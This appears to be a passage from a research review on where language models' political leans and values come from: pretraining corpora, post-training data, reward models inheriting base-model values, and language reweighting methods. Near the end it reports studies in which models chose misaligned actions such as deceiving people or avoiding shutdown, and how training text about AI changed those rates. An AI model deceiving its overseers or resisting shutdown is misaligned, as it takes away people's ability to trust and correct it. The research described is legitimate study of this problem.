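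The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, and they dropped a fourth model that always chose the first answer. The three remaining base models mostly gave the same answer either way, so answer order does not explain their scores. But a model that tends to say "support" to any proposal would also pass this check, and it would score near the centre because some proposals are liberal and others are conservative. Also asking each question in its opposite form, as Faulborn and colleagues did, would reveal this tendency.

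Rozado's later work, *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, reports more mixed results. Rozado had 24 models write freely about European politics and used GPT-4o mini to rate the text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

| Subject | Base models: left | Base models: right | Post-trained models: left | Post-trained models: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream ideologies | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
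| Political parties | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18 | −0.46 | 0.06 | −0.77 |

For mainstream ideologies, the gap between left and right was 0.27 in base models and 0.55 in post-trained ones, so about half of the gap existed before post-training. For parties, less than a quarter of it did. The base models often wrote incoherently, which probably brought their scores closer to zero.

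Base and post-trained models may also differ less when the prompt helps the base models answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) included examples in the prompt because the base models would not otherwise answer yes or no. With these examples, post-training had a small or moderate effect on most questions, but it reversed the lean on a few, including one about stay-at-home parenting.

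A model's tendency to favour one country over another seems to depend heavily on post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, described incidents between two countries to seven base models and their post-trained versions, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were nearly neutral, including Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, even though Bladon and Bent describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese. After post-training, the odds that Qwen favoured China rose from slightly below even to about 18 to 1, while models from all three Western companies shifted against China.

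This is good evidence against the idea that a mostly Chinese corpus is enough to make a model favour China, but loyalty to a country is different from a left-wing or right-wing lean. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have preferences that their test does not reveal. Researchers can change a model's answers by training it on state-coordinated news.

*Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers moved models to the political left or right by continuing their pretraining on partisan text. This shows that a corpus can cause a lean, but not that the ordinary mix of web text causes the lean in today's chatbots.

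### Separating the two stages

The two sides mostly measure different things. A correlation depends on the pattern of a model's stances, not on their strength. If a base model's stances were all a tenth as strong as its corpus's, the correlation would be 1, but the model would score close to the centre on a political test. Pretraining could therefore give a model a weak lean that post-training strengthens.

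Post-training might strengthen the left lean. Its political text is more one-sided than that used in pretraining, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's example answers. Reward models may also introduce other values. Or post-training might make a model always give its most likely answer. About 64% of the political documents in Dolma 3 lean left, and on a question with that mix, such a model would give the left's answer every time. The near-certain answers of text-davinci-003 fit this explanation. But Aldahoul and colleagues scored each base model on its most frequent answers and still found two of the three near the centre, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

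An experiment could test whether a model's political lean comes from pretraining or post-training. Researchers would pretrain copies of one model on corpora matched for subject, genre and size, with left-leaning and right-leaning documents in ratios of 2 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 2. They would post-train one version of each copy on the usual data and another on the same data without its political documents, then test every version with reversed statements and free-text answers. If the lean followed the corpus ratio with both sets of post-training data, pretraining would be the main source. If all the copies leaned equally far left after the usual post-training, and none leaned left when the political documents were removed, the source would be the political text in post-training.

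Ceron and colleagues leave experiments that modify the training data to future work. One that needs less compute would remove the political documents from OLMo 3's example answers and repeat only the post-training. They make up 2.6% of those answers, so removing them would leave the rest of the training almost unchanged.

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado moved models to chosen political positions with a modest amount of further training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that strengthening a partisan direction in Llama 3.1's internal activity made its text more partisan. The models had apparently learned more than one political outlook, so much of their political lean is probably in the answers they give by default. Neither result shows that a model's portrayal of a conservative matches what conservatives say.

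### From documents to authors

Researchers can't infer the number of left-leaning authors from the number of left-leaning documents, because some authors write far more than others. To attribute a corpus's political lean to who wrote it, they would also have to rule out differences in what people write about and mistakes in the labels.

Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents were more often about racial and sexual minorities, renewable energy and housing, while right-leaning ones were more often about taxes, Christianity, guns and policing. In RefinedWeb, five times as many documents took a position on minority rights as on immigration, and the documents on minority rights were also more one-sided.

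The eight issues' unequal weight explains little of the overall leftward lean. By the paper's counts for RefinedWeb, 69% of all positions were on the left. Weighting every issue equally would lower the figure only to 68%, because on each issue most documents took the left's side. A different list of issues might give a different result, since this one has no separate category for religion or gun ownership.

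Some kinds of writing may also attract authors from one side of politics. A reader commenting on Rozado's article suggested that most policy recommendations online come from charities, academics and newspaper columnists who want governments to do more. A model asked for recommendations would then draw on those authors, even if its corpus were balanced overall. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that the older BERT models were generally more socially conservative than GPT models, and suggested that this might be because early models learned more from books and less from the web. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has had a controlled test.

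The labels may also be unreliable, because an accurate statement can look partisan. The document classifier's instructions list "estate tax" as left-wing and "death tax" as right-wing. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so a neutral guide to inheritance could be labelled left-wing. A page that correctly explains how emissions warm the planet might also seem to support climate policy. In the post-training data, one common topic had keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", and the classifier may have counted an assistant's refusal to insult a minority as left-leaning. Experts could check a sample of the labelled documents and set aside those that only state facts. If the ratio then fell sharply, much of the apparent lean would have come from the labels.

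### When a lean is an error

Whether a political lean is an error depends on the population the model is meant to represent. If that population is American voters, pollsters can measure the error. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on a scale where the average strong Democrat is 0 and the average strong Republican is 1. The median voter was at about 0.30, and roughly half of the models' positions on individual issues were below 0, to the left of the average strong Democrat. That is a large systematic error for anyone using these models to predict a vote. The same answers might be close to the average in a country where most voters favour a larger welfare state.

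Matching the electorate's views on a question of fact can make a model less accurate, for instance if half of a country's voters do not accept that human activity is warming the planet.

Many questions about values, such as whether taxes should rise, do not specify whose views the answer should reflect. These questions have no agreed neutral answer against which to measure error, so Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias". Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text, since giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism. A model can instead describe what the main groups think and why. Researchers can check this description against what members of each group say. If the model caricatures conservatives or liberals, the description is wrong, whatever answer the model gives by default.

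The harm from a skewed default also depends on how people use the model. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes shifted by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without that instruction. The researchers detected no effect on attitudes when the model had no instruction to persuade. But a campaign that replaced its opinion polls with the same model's answers would carry the model's full skew into its estimates of public opinion.

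## Reward models that inherit values from their base models

A reward model, which scores answers during post-training, starts out as a language model and is then trained on human judgments. Errors in the concepts it learned during pretraining could survive in its scores, even though those scores should reflect the views of the people who made the judgments. This may have happened in the reward models that misranked answers in African American English.

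### How a language model becomes a reward model

To build a reward model, developers take a language model, often one that has already had some post-training, and replace its last step. Instead of turning its internal activity into a probability for every token, the model now turns it into a single number, the reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to prompt x. It then learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which

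P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can learn from a pair of answers only about the ways they differ. Suppose raters always preferred clear answers to muddled ones, but never compared a clear answer praising independence with a clear answer praising family. Many different rewards for independence and family would then fit the data equally well. The model must still score both answers, and it does so using concepts it learned before it was trained on the raters' choices.

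Ordinary preference data leave many such questions open. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the stance of answers on topics such as immigration and abortion in two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining affects how a reward model handles unfamiliar cases. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 on the same corpus, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, all on the same preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. But when two models with different pretraining picked the best of 16 newly written answers, they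 disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often.

### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the values of ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst, in various wordings. The reward models scored 263 possible one-word answers. These came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure concern with agency, or a person's own goals (words such as "freedom" and "success"), and with communion, or ties with others (words such as "love" and "family").

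When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. A model that gave "freedom" a high score after any prompt would not produce this reversal.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the higher group would beat a random ranking from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

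Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral categories, are harder to interpret. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words related to authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words related to care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect how the models score those words after any prompt.

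The ten models also differ in size and in the data their developers used. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. An earlier study by the same group compared a more closely matched pair, a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model that one developer had trained on the same preferences. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom". The choice of dictionary can't explain this result, because the search covered the whole vocabulary.

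### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues also examined two of the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before and after post-training. They ranked 82 nouns by the probability each model gave them as answers to the same prompts. Both versions showed the same difference between agency and communion, including the reversal, so the difference between the two models existed before either had learned from human preferences.

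They also calculated which reward would turn one language model into the other. In theory, training with a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two models that give a token the probabilities p and q, the reward that would turn the first model into the second is therefore log(q ÷ p), apart from a scale and a constant. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can have enormous ratios, so the researchers weighted the result by the average probability:

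score = ½(p + q) × log(q ÷ p)

A word with a probability of 5% in Gemma and 30% in Llama scores about 0.31. A stray symbol with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama scores only about 0.000003, even though the ratio between its probabilities is much larger.

Of some 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for turning Gemma into Llama and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared post-trained Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters with post-trained Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the difference is unlikely to be limited to small models. But all 21 comparisons used the same question, and because they used post-trained models, the direct evidence from pretraining comes from a single pair of small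 models.

### The same preferences with different starting models

To test whether human preferences can override such a difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both in the same way on the same preference pairs. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and sets of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback.

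The Skywork models were measured after every 1,000 training steps, or 16,000 pairs. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first measurement and narrowed over the next three. It then stayed about the same for the rest of training, which included a complete second pass through the data.

The scores first changed in the expected direction. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The preferences contained some information about agency and communion, but too little to make the two models' scores converge.

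Larger datasets reduced the final gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to close most of it. Which dataset the pairs came from made little difference. However, a third model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the others did not narrow during the Skywork training. A gap remained even after training on the largest set.

A wide gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suggest it may also preserve the model's values. If so, the number of pairs a developer needs depends on the training method, and 100,000 is not a general threshold.

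The experiment has other limits. The researchers tracked the gap with a single question. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may preserve more of the original model than full training would. They also report only one model for each combination of starting model and dataset, so some differences between datasets could be due to chance.

A question about the greatest thing ever has no single correct answer, but if raters as a group lean towards either "love" or "freedom", two reward models that rank the words in opposite orders can't both represent those raters. Nobody asked the people who supplied the preferences the 54 questions, so it is unclear which model is closer to their views. Surveying them would be an inexpensive way to measure each model's error.

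### How well inherited values survive further training

Language models also keep some of their earlier differences after preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models balance honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone who knows about baking thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what that person would say. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either.

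Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on two preference datasets with two training methods. The weight each model put on qualities such as being informative changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset affected these weights, but the two models did not converge, and Qwen continued to put more weight than Llama on being informative. One of the methods used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama, and even this did not make Qwen's weights match Llama's.

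This agrees with Christian and colleagues' finding that a gap narrows early and then persists. But the two studies differ on Qwen. As a reward model, it favoured words such as "love" more than Llama did, while in the politeness test it generally put slightly less weight on kindness. These results don't contradict each other, because the versions of Qwen differed in size and the tests had little in common. They suggest that a preference for words of communion is a poor guide to how a model will treat people.

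In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a clue to why preference training leaves old values in place. They trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on example answers to opinion questions, with a different mix of Democrats' and Republicans' answers for each copy. A second round of example answers, split about evenly between the parties, brought every copy close to an even balance. When the second round used balanced preference pairs instead, each copy stayed close to the lean it had after the first round. Restoring balance in a copy with an extreme lean required a set of pairs that mostly favoured the other party.

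That experiment used the pairs to train the language model directly, with a method that keeps it close to its earlier version. Reward models are usually trained without this constraint, so they may be easier to change. But evenly split pairs do little to change an existing preference in either kind of model.

These values may not come only from pretraining. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, training on example answers largely set a model's stances, and later preference training with the usual datasets hardly changed them. Christian and colleagues started their reward models from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the gap they measured may come from the example answers that Meta and Google used in post-training.

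### Inheritance from pretraining and inheritance from authors

These studies show that reward models inherit values from their base models, and in one case that the difference in values began in pretraining. They do not show that the difference comes from who wrote the pretraining text. Llama and Gemma also differ in their filters, mix of languages, tokenizers, design and length of training, and neither Meta nor Google publishes its corpus. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models differed even though the same people had written all their training text.

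Chance alone probably can't explain the gap between Llama and Gemma, because it appears across many sizes of both. But models in one family share much of their training recipe, and any part of that recipe could be responsible. Qwen's preference for communion, for example, may not come from Chinese authors, because Google's Gemma also favours communion more than Llama does.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the example answers used to post-train two models, OLMo and T5, and measured 32 biases in reasoning, such as responding differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same example answers. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. The paper notes that researchers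 could instead pretrain versions of one model on different corpora and post-train them identically, but calls this costly and unrealistic.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and then gave them all the same post-training. They tested whether each model chose acceptable actions or misaligned ones, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the text, reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the share was 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

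A difference in pretraining text can survive identical post-training, but its effect can reverse. In one experiment, extra documents about badly behaved AI made the base model worse, but after post-training the model was better than one trained without them. The experiment varied the text's subject rather than its authorship, and it did not test reward models.

The missing experiment would vary only who wrote the training text. Researchers would collect English text by writers from two regions, matched for subject, type of publication and length. They would pretrain copies of one model on text from the first region, text from the second, and an equal mix, with five random seeds for each. They would then turn every base model directly into a reward model using the same preference pairs, so that no company's example answers could affect the scores. They would compare those scores with the answers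 of people from both regions.

If the scores shifted steadily with the mix of authors, and by more than they varied between seeds, authorship would be the cause. If the scores varied as much between seeds as between regions, there would be no evidence that authorship had an effect. Repeating the experiment without matching the topics would show how much of any effect comes from what each region's authors write about.

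This need not be very expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to train each of their models on 550 billion tokens. If the computation needed is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, a model with 2 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 1,000 hours. Pretraining all 15 models would then take about 15,000 hours, less than one of theirs, although collecting matched text from known authors could be harder than paying for the computation.

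### Rater errors and concept errors

Human raters make mistakes too, but averaging many ratings reduces their random errors, whereas a reward model applies the same standard every time and so repeats errors that averaging cannot remove. Suppose the target population thinks it equally good to advise a graduate to move away for a better job or to stay near family. Each rater's comparison is off by a random amount, typically 2 points. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of 100 raters is typically off by 2 ÷ √100 = 0.2 points, and the average of 10,000 raters by 0.02.

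Now suppose that a reward model's learned concept of good advice adds 0.5 points to any answer in favour of moving away. It makes the same error on every question of this kind, so averaging a thousand scores still leaves an error of 0.5. A language model trained on those scores gets a higher reward by always recommending the move, so the error can decide every close case even though it is smaller than a single rater's.

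Combining several reward models helps only if their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five worked better than single models, especially when each member was pretrained separately. But some errors remained because all five models made them, such as giving high scores to long replies that did not answer the question. The five had learned from the same corpus and the same preferences, so the shared errors could have come from either.

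Some shared errors may be correctable inside the model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced some biases, but not others, without making the rewards less accurate. Researchers must identify a bias before they can correct it this way, and a moral outlook is harder to identify than a preference for long answers.

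Raters also share errors, particularly if they come from one population. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then k raters are worth only

n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 100 raters in the example are worth about 9, and their average is typically off by 0.66 points, which is more than the reward model's 0.5. However many raters a developer adds, they will never be worth more than 1 ÷ ρ, or 10.

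Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families that acted as judges. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three tests of reasoning about short texts, and to 2.0 on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models reproduced the spread of human answers only about as well as two to four people's answers would. Adding any number of similar models would barely have improved this. The judges in both studies were general language models rather than reward models, but using models from different companies did not make their errors independent.

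Kohli estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours the humans. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing at random from 100 people's answers, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of those answers. If most of the 100 people shared a misconception, the calculation would count it as correct.

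*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people's estimates converged after they saw one another's, but did not become more accurate. Close agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right or that they represent anyone else. A developer whose raters all live in one country would learn more about a worldwide population by adding a few dozen people from other countries than by adding another thousand from the same one.

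## Attempts to correct the mix: reweighting text and collecting more

A developer who finds that a group wrote too little of a corpus can give the group's text more weight in training or collect more of it. Reweighting is much cheaper, but it works only if the group wrote some of the corpus and those writers resemble the rest of the group. Most experience with reweighting comes from balancing languages, because a program can identify a page's language far more reliably than its author's age, class or politics.

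### Sampling each language by n^α

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion tokens of a small language. If the model reads everything once, the small language makes up 0.1% of its training. A common way to raise this share is to draw text from each language with a probability proportional to

n^α

where n is the number of tokens in the language and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the shares stay as they are, and at α = 0 every language gets the same share. With α = 0.3 and n in billions, English counts as 1,000^0.3 = 7.94 and the small language as 1^0.3 = 1. The small language therefore gets 1 ÷ 8.94, or 11.2% of the training. If the run is as long as before, the model reads the small language's text about 112 times.

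| α | Small language's share of training | Passes through the small language | Passes through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 0.5 |

The published value of α for XLM-R, an early model of 100 languages, is misleading. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the model, reported α = 0.3. According to *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022), its developers used 0.7. In the example above, someone who copied the published 0.3 would repeat the small language's text 14 times as often as someone who used 0.7.

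The formula also does not account for how many people speak a language. Two languages with equal amounts of text get equal weight, even if one has 90 million speakers and the other has 90,000. It does not change who wrote the text within a language either. If Uyghur's share of training were raised, for example, state media would still account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) proposed spreading training as evenly as possible over the languages while capping the number of passes through the text of each. This worked better than sampling by an exponent, which tended to make models memorise the text of small languages. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used this method with a cap of six. Its multilingual models were trained on the Swedish and Persian text once, the Finnish 1.8 times, the Estonian 4.5 times, and the text in all the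 other languages six times. A cap of six would give the small language in the example 0.6% of training instead of 11.2%.

### How often a model can reread the same text

A cap of six may be too cautious. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 small models on a limited amount of one kind of text mixed with unlimited text of another kind, such as 50 million tokens of German in a stream of English. The number of passes is

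r = h × D ÷ T

where h is the scarce text's share of training, D is the length of the run in tokens and T is the amount of scarce text. As r rose, the models at first predicted new German text better. Beyond a certain point they got worse, because they were memorising the German they had already read. The best number of passes reached 15 to 20 in the longer runs, and the results for French and Swahili were similar.

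In the worked example, 15 to 20 passes would give the small language between 1.5% and 2% of training. Setting α = 0.3 gives it 112 passes, more than five times the highest number that helped any of these models. But the largest model had only 805 million parameters. The best number of passes rose with the length of the training run and fell with the size of the model, so the limit for a large model trained on a trillion tokens is unknown.

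Repeated text loses its value sooner when no new text is mixed in. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares training on repeated whole corpora with training on new text. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as the same amount of new text. The average value of the repeated text fell to half that of new text after four or five passes in the shorter runs and about ten in the longest. In about a quarter of the runs that allowed the comparison, the model ended up predicting new text worse than if it had been trained on the corpus only once. Repeating each portion several times in a row was worse than spreading the repeats over the whole run.

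These experiments measure how well a model predicts new text from the same source, not how well it represents a language's speakers. If 500 people wrote most of the small language's text, training on it 112 times gives the model more exposure to those people's habits but adds no text by anyone else.

Even in fairly large languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili, it is hard to find enough text to train a model without repetition, according to *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models improve with size and data. When a quality filter causes the shortage, though, loosening the filter is better than repeating the text it kept. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of pages, as rated by a widely used filter, with drawing on roughly the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the penalty per token was 2.33 for the broader selection and 2.80 for the narrower one, even though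 the test used the same text that the filter's makers had taken as their standard of quality. This strengthens the case for restoring some of the pages that filters discard.

### Letting a small model choose the weights

Developers can use a small proxy model to set the weights before training the large one, instead of choosing α by hand. DoReMi, an influential early method, compares the proxy's penalty on each source of text with that of a reference model trained earlier. It gives more weight to the sources where the proxy's penalty exceeds the reference model's by the most, since the proxy has the most left to learn from them.

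Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025), in *XDoGE*, extended a later method, DoGE, to six languages: English, Spanish, Portuguese, Catalan, Galician and Basque. At each step, the method works out how training on one source would change the proxy's parameters and how far this agrees with the changes that all the sources together call for. If W measures the agreement, then

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(cW)

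where c controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose three sources start with a third of the weight each, and their values of cW are 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Their new shares are 40%, 33% and 27%. A source therefore gains weight if learning from it also helps the model with the others.

Without a safeguard, this process can become self-reinforcing. Once a source's weight is close to zero, the proxy is trained on almost none of its text, which leaves no way to find out that the source would be useful. In trials with the three largest proxies, Basque, which is unrelated to the other five languages, received 43% to 50% of the weight. Lacunza and colleagues therefore guaranteed every source at least 2%, which kept Basque between 16% and 22%. In one run, reweighting raised Galician's share of the text from 0.19% to 13% and cut English's from 45% to 20%.

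This meant up to 450 passes through the Galician text for the models then trained from scratch. In only about half of the six languages did these models do better than models trained on equal shares of each language. The comparison provides little evidence about the value of raising Galician's share, because equal shares also give Galician 17% of training and repeat its text hundreds of times.

A better test used a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on all six languages. The researchers trained one copy further with the languages in their natural proportions and another with the XDoGE weights. The table gives average accuracy on a set of language tasks.

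| Language | Natural proportions | XDoGE weights |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 53.4% | 54.8% |
| Spanish | 48.7% | 50.5% |
| Basque | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Galician | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| Portuguese | 54.0% | 52.9% |
| English | 53.1% | 52.1% |

Scores rose in three languages and fell in three, and the overall average hardly changed. Galician scored slightly lower even though its share had risen most steeply. The clearest success came from training a smaller model further with the XDoGE weights, which beat equal shares in five of the six languages, though by less than a point in each. Lacunza and colleagues conclude that adjusting language weights is unlikely to improve performance in every language at once.

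Neither DoReMi nor XDoGE includes a target population in its objective. Both choose weights that reduce the prediction penalty on whatever sources the developer has, and developers judge the result by that penalty or by test scores. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of such techniques, lists the overrepresentation of majority perspectives among the defects of web text, and fairness among the possible aims of correcting it. But weights chosen to minimise the penalty would make a model fairer only by accident. A method aimed at representation would have to compare the model's answers with those of the target population, such as Galician speakers, and adjust the weights until the two agreed.

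### When weights lose their effect

A developer can also leave the amount of each text unchanged and multiply its training penalty by a number called an importance weight. With a larger weight, text in the small language is still shown only once but changes the model's parameters more. In theory, this has the same effect on average as showing the text more often.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of reweighting can fade during training. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs and gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the animal with the larger weight. After enough passes through the photographs, this tendency disappeared, and networks trained with very different weightings made much the same decisions. The likely reason is that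 weights change how much each mistake counts, and a large network can learn to classify every training photograph correctly.

Two common techniques, penalising large parameters and rescaling the network's internal activity during training, restored some of the effect of weighting. Leaving out some of the photographs of one animal also changed the network's decisions. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained mathematically how weights affect both the course of training and its results.

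This finding probably matters less for pretraining than it first appears. A language model can't predict every token of the web correctly, because the same opening leads to many different continuations. Its predictions are therefore a compromise between authors, and weights affect that compromise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, confirmed that weighting works in pretraining. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven tokens of general knowledge for each token of mathematics. Doubling the weight on mathematics, without changing the text, raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 27.7% to 38.6% and slightly improved general knowledge.

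The cat and dog result is more concerning for small collections that a model trains on many times. After 112 passes, a large model may have memorised much of the small language's text, and would then learn little from extra weight on that text. The same could happen in post-training, where developers often make several passes through a small set of examples.

Li and colleagues also designed a rule, LARE, that sets the weights automatically during training. It makes each weight inversely proportional to the square root of the current penalty, so text that is harder to predict counts for less. This improved scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but it could work against neglected authors. Yang found that the penalty per token was 0.56 higher for African American English than for standard English. If the two penalties were 3.56 and 3.0, LARE would give the dialect about 8%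 less weight. DoReMi, which also raises test scores, might give the dialect more weight if its proxy lagged further behind on it.

### Shares too small to learn from

A model may learn almost nothing from a source that makes up too small a share of its training text, however long it trains. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web pages with short biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text, but learned steadily more once their share passed 30%. At a share of 20%, it still learned almost nothing when the researchers extended the training until it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

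They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the average penalty in proportion to how often that fact comes up. If 1% of the text is spread evenly over a million facts, each fact accounts for a hundred-millionth of the text, so the model reduces its penalty more by using the same capacity to predict ordinary web pages a little better. Training for longer does not change this comparison, but giving the facts a larger share of the text does, as does using a larger model, which has capacity left over after learning the more common patterns.

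The thresholds of 25% or 30% do not apply to today's large models. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls along a regular curve as models grow, and they observed similar jumps in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Invented biographies are also an extreme case, because nothing about one person helps to predict another. The grammar of a dialect recurs in almost every sentence, and a model can reuse concepts from a larger language when it learns a small one, so it should need a smaller share of text to learn these than to learn unconnected facts. The figures from the Nigerian surveys are more like the unconnected facts in the biographies.

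The result also casts doubt on weights chosen using small proxy models. A proxy may show no benefit from a minority source because it is too small to learn from that source, while the full-sized model could. Lacunza and colleagues used proxies with between 70 million and 500 million parameters.

Gu and colleagues suggest two remedies for a collection that makes up a small share of the training text. A developer can discard part of the collection at random, so that each remaining fact comes up more often, or add versions of the text rewritten in a more compact form. Both helped models recall more biographies, including real ones from Wikipedia. Either would be reasonable for a table of health statistics, but with a community's own writing, discarding text drops some of its few authors, and rewriting replaces their way of writing with someone else's. A developer who wants a model to learn how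 the community writes, as well as its facts, would do better to raise the collection's share or use a larger model.

### A small amount of writing about AI

On some subjects, a small amount of text can have a large effect. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding about 1% invented text about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Researchers, journalists and novelists who write about dangerous AI are a tiny part of humanity, but they write much of the text from which a model learns how an AI behaves.

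Removing most documents about AI, which took out about 9% of the text, had a smaller effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Existing writing about AI therefore seems to make models behave somewhat worse, although the block list was broad and removed other material too. Adding invented text about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the corpus, raised misaligned choices from the original 45% to 51%.

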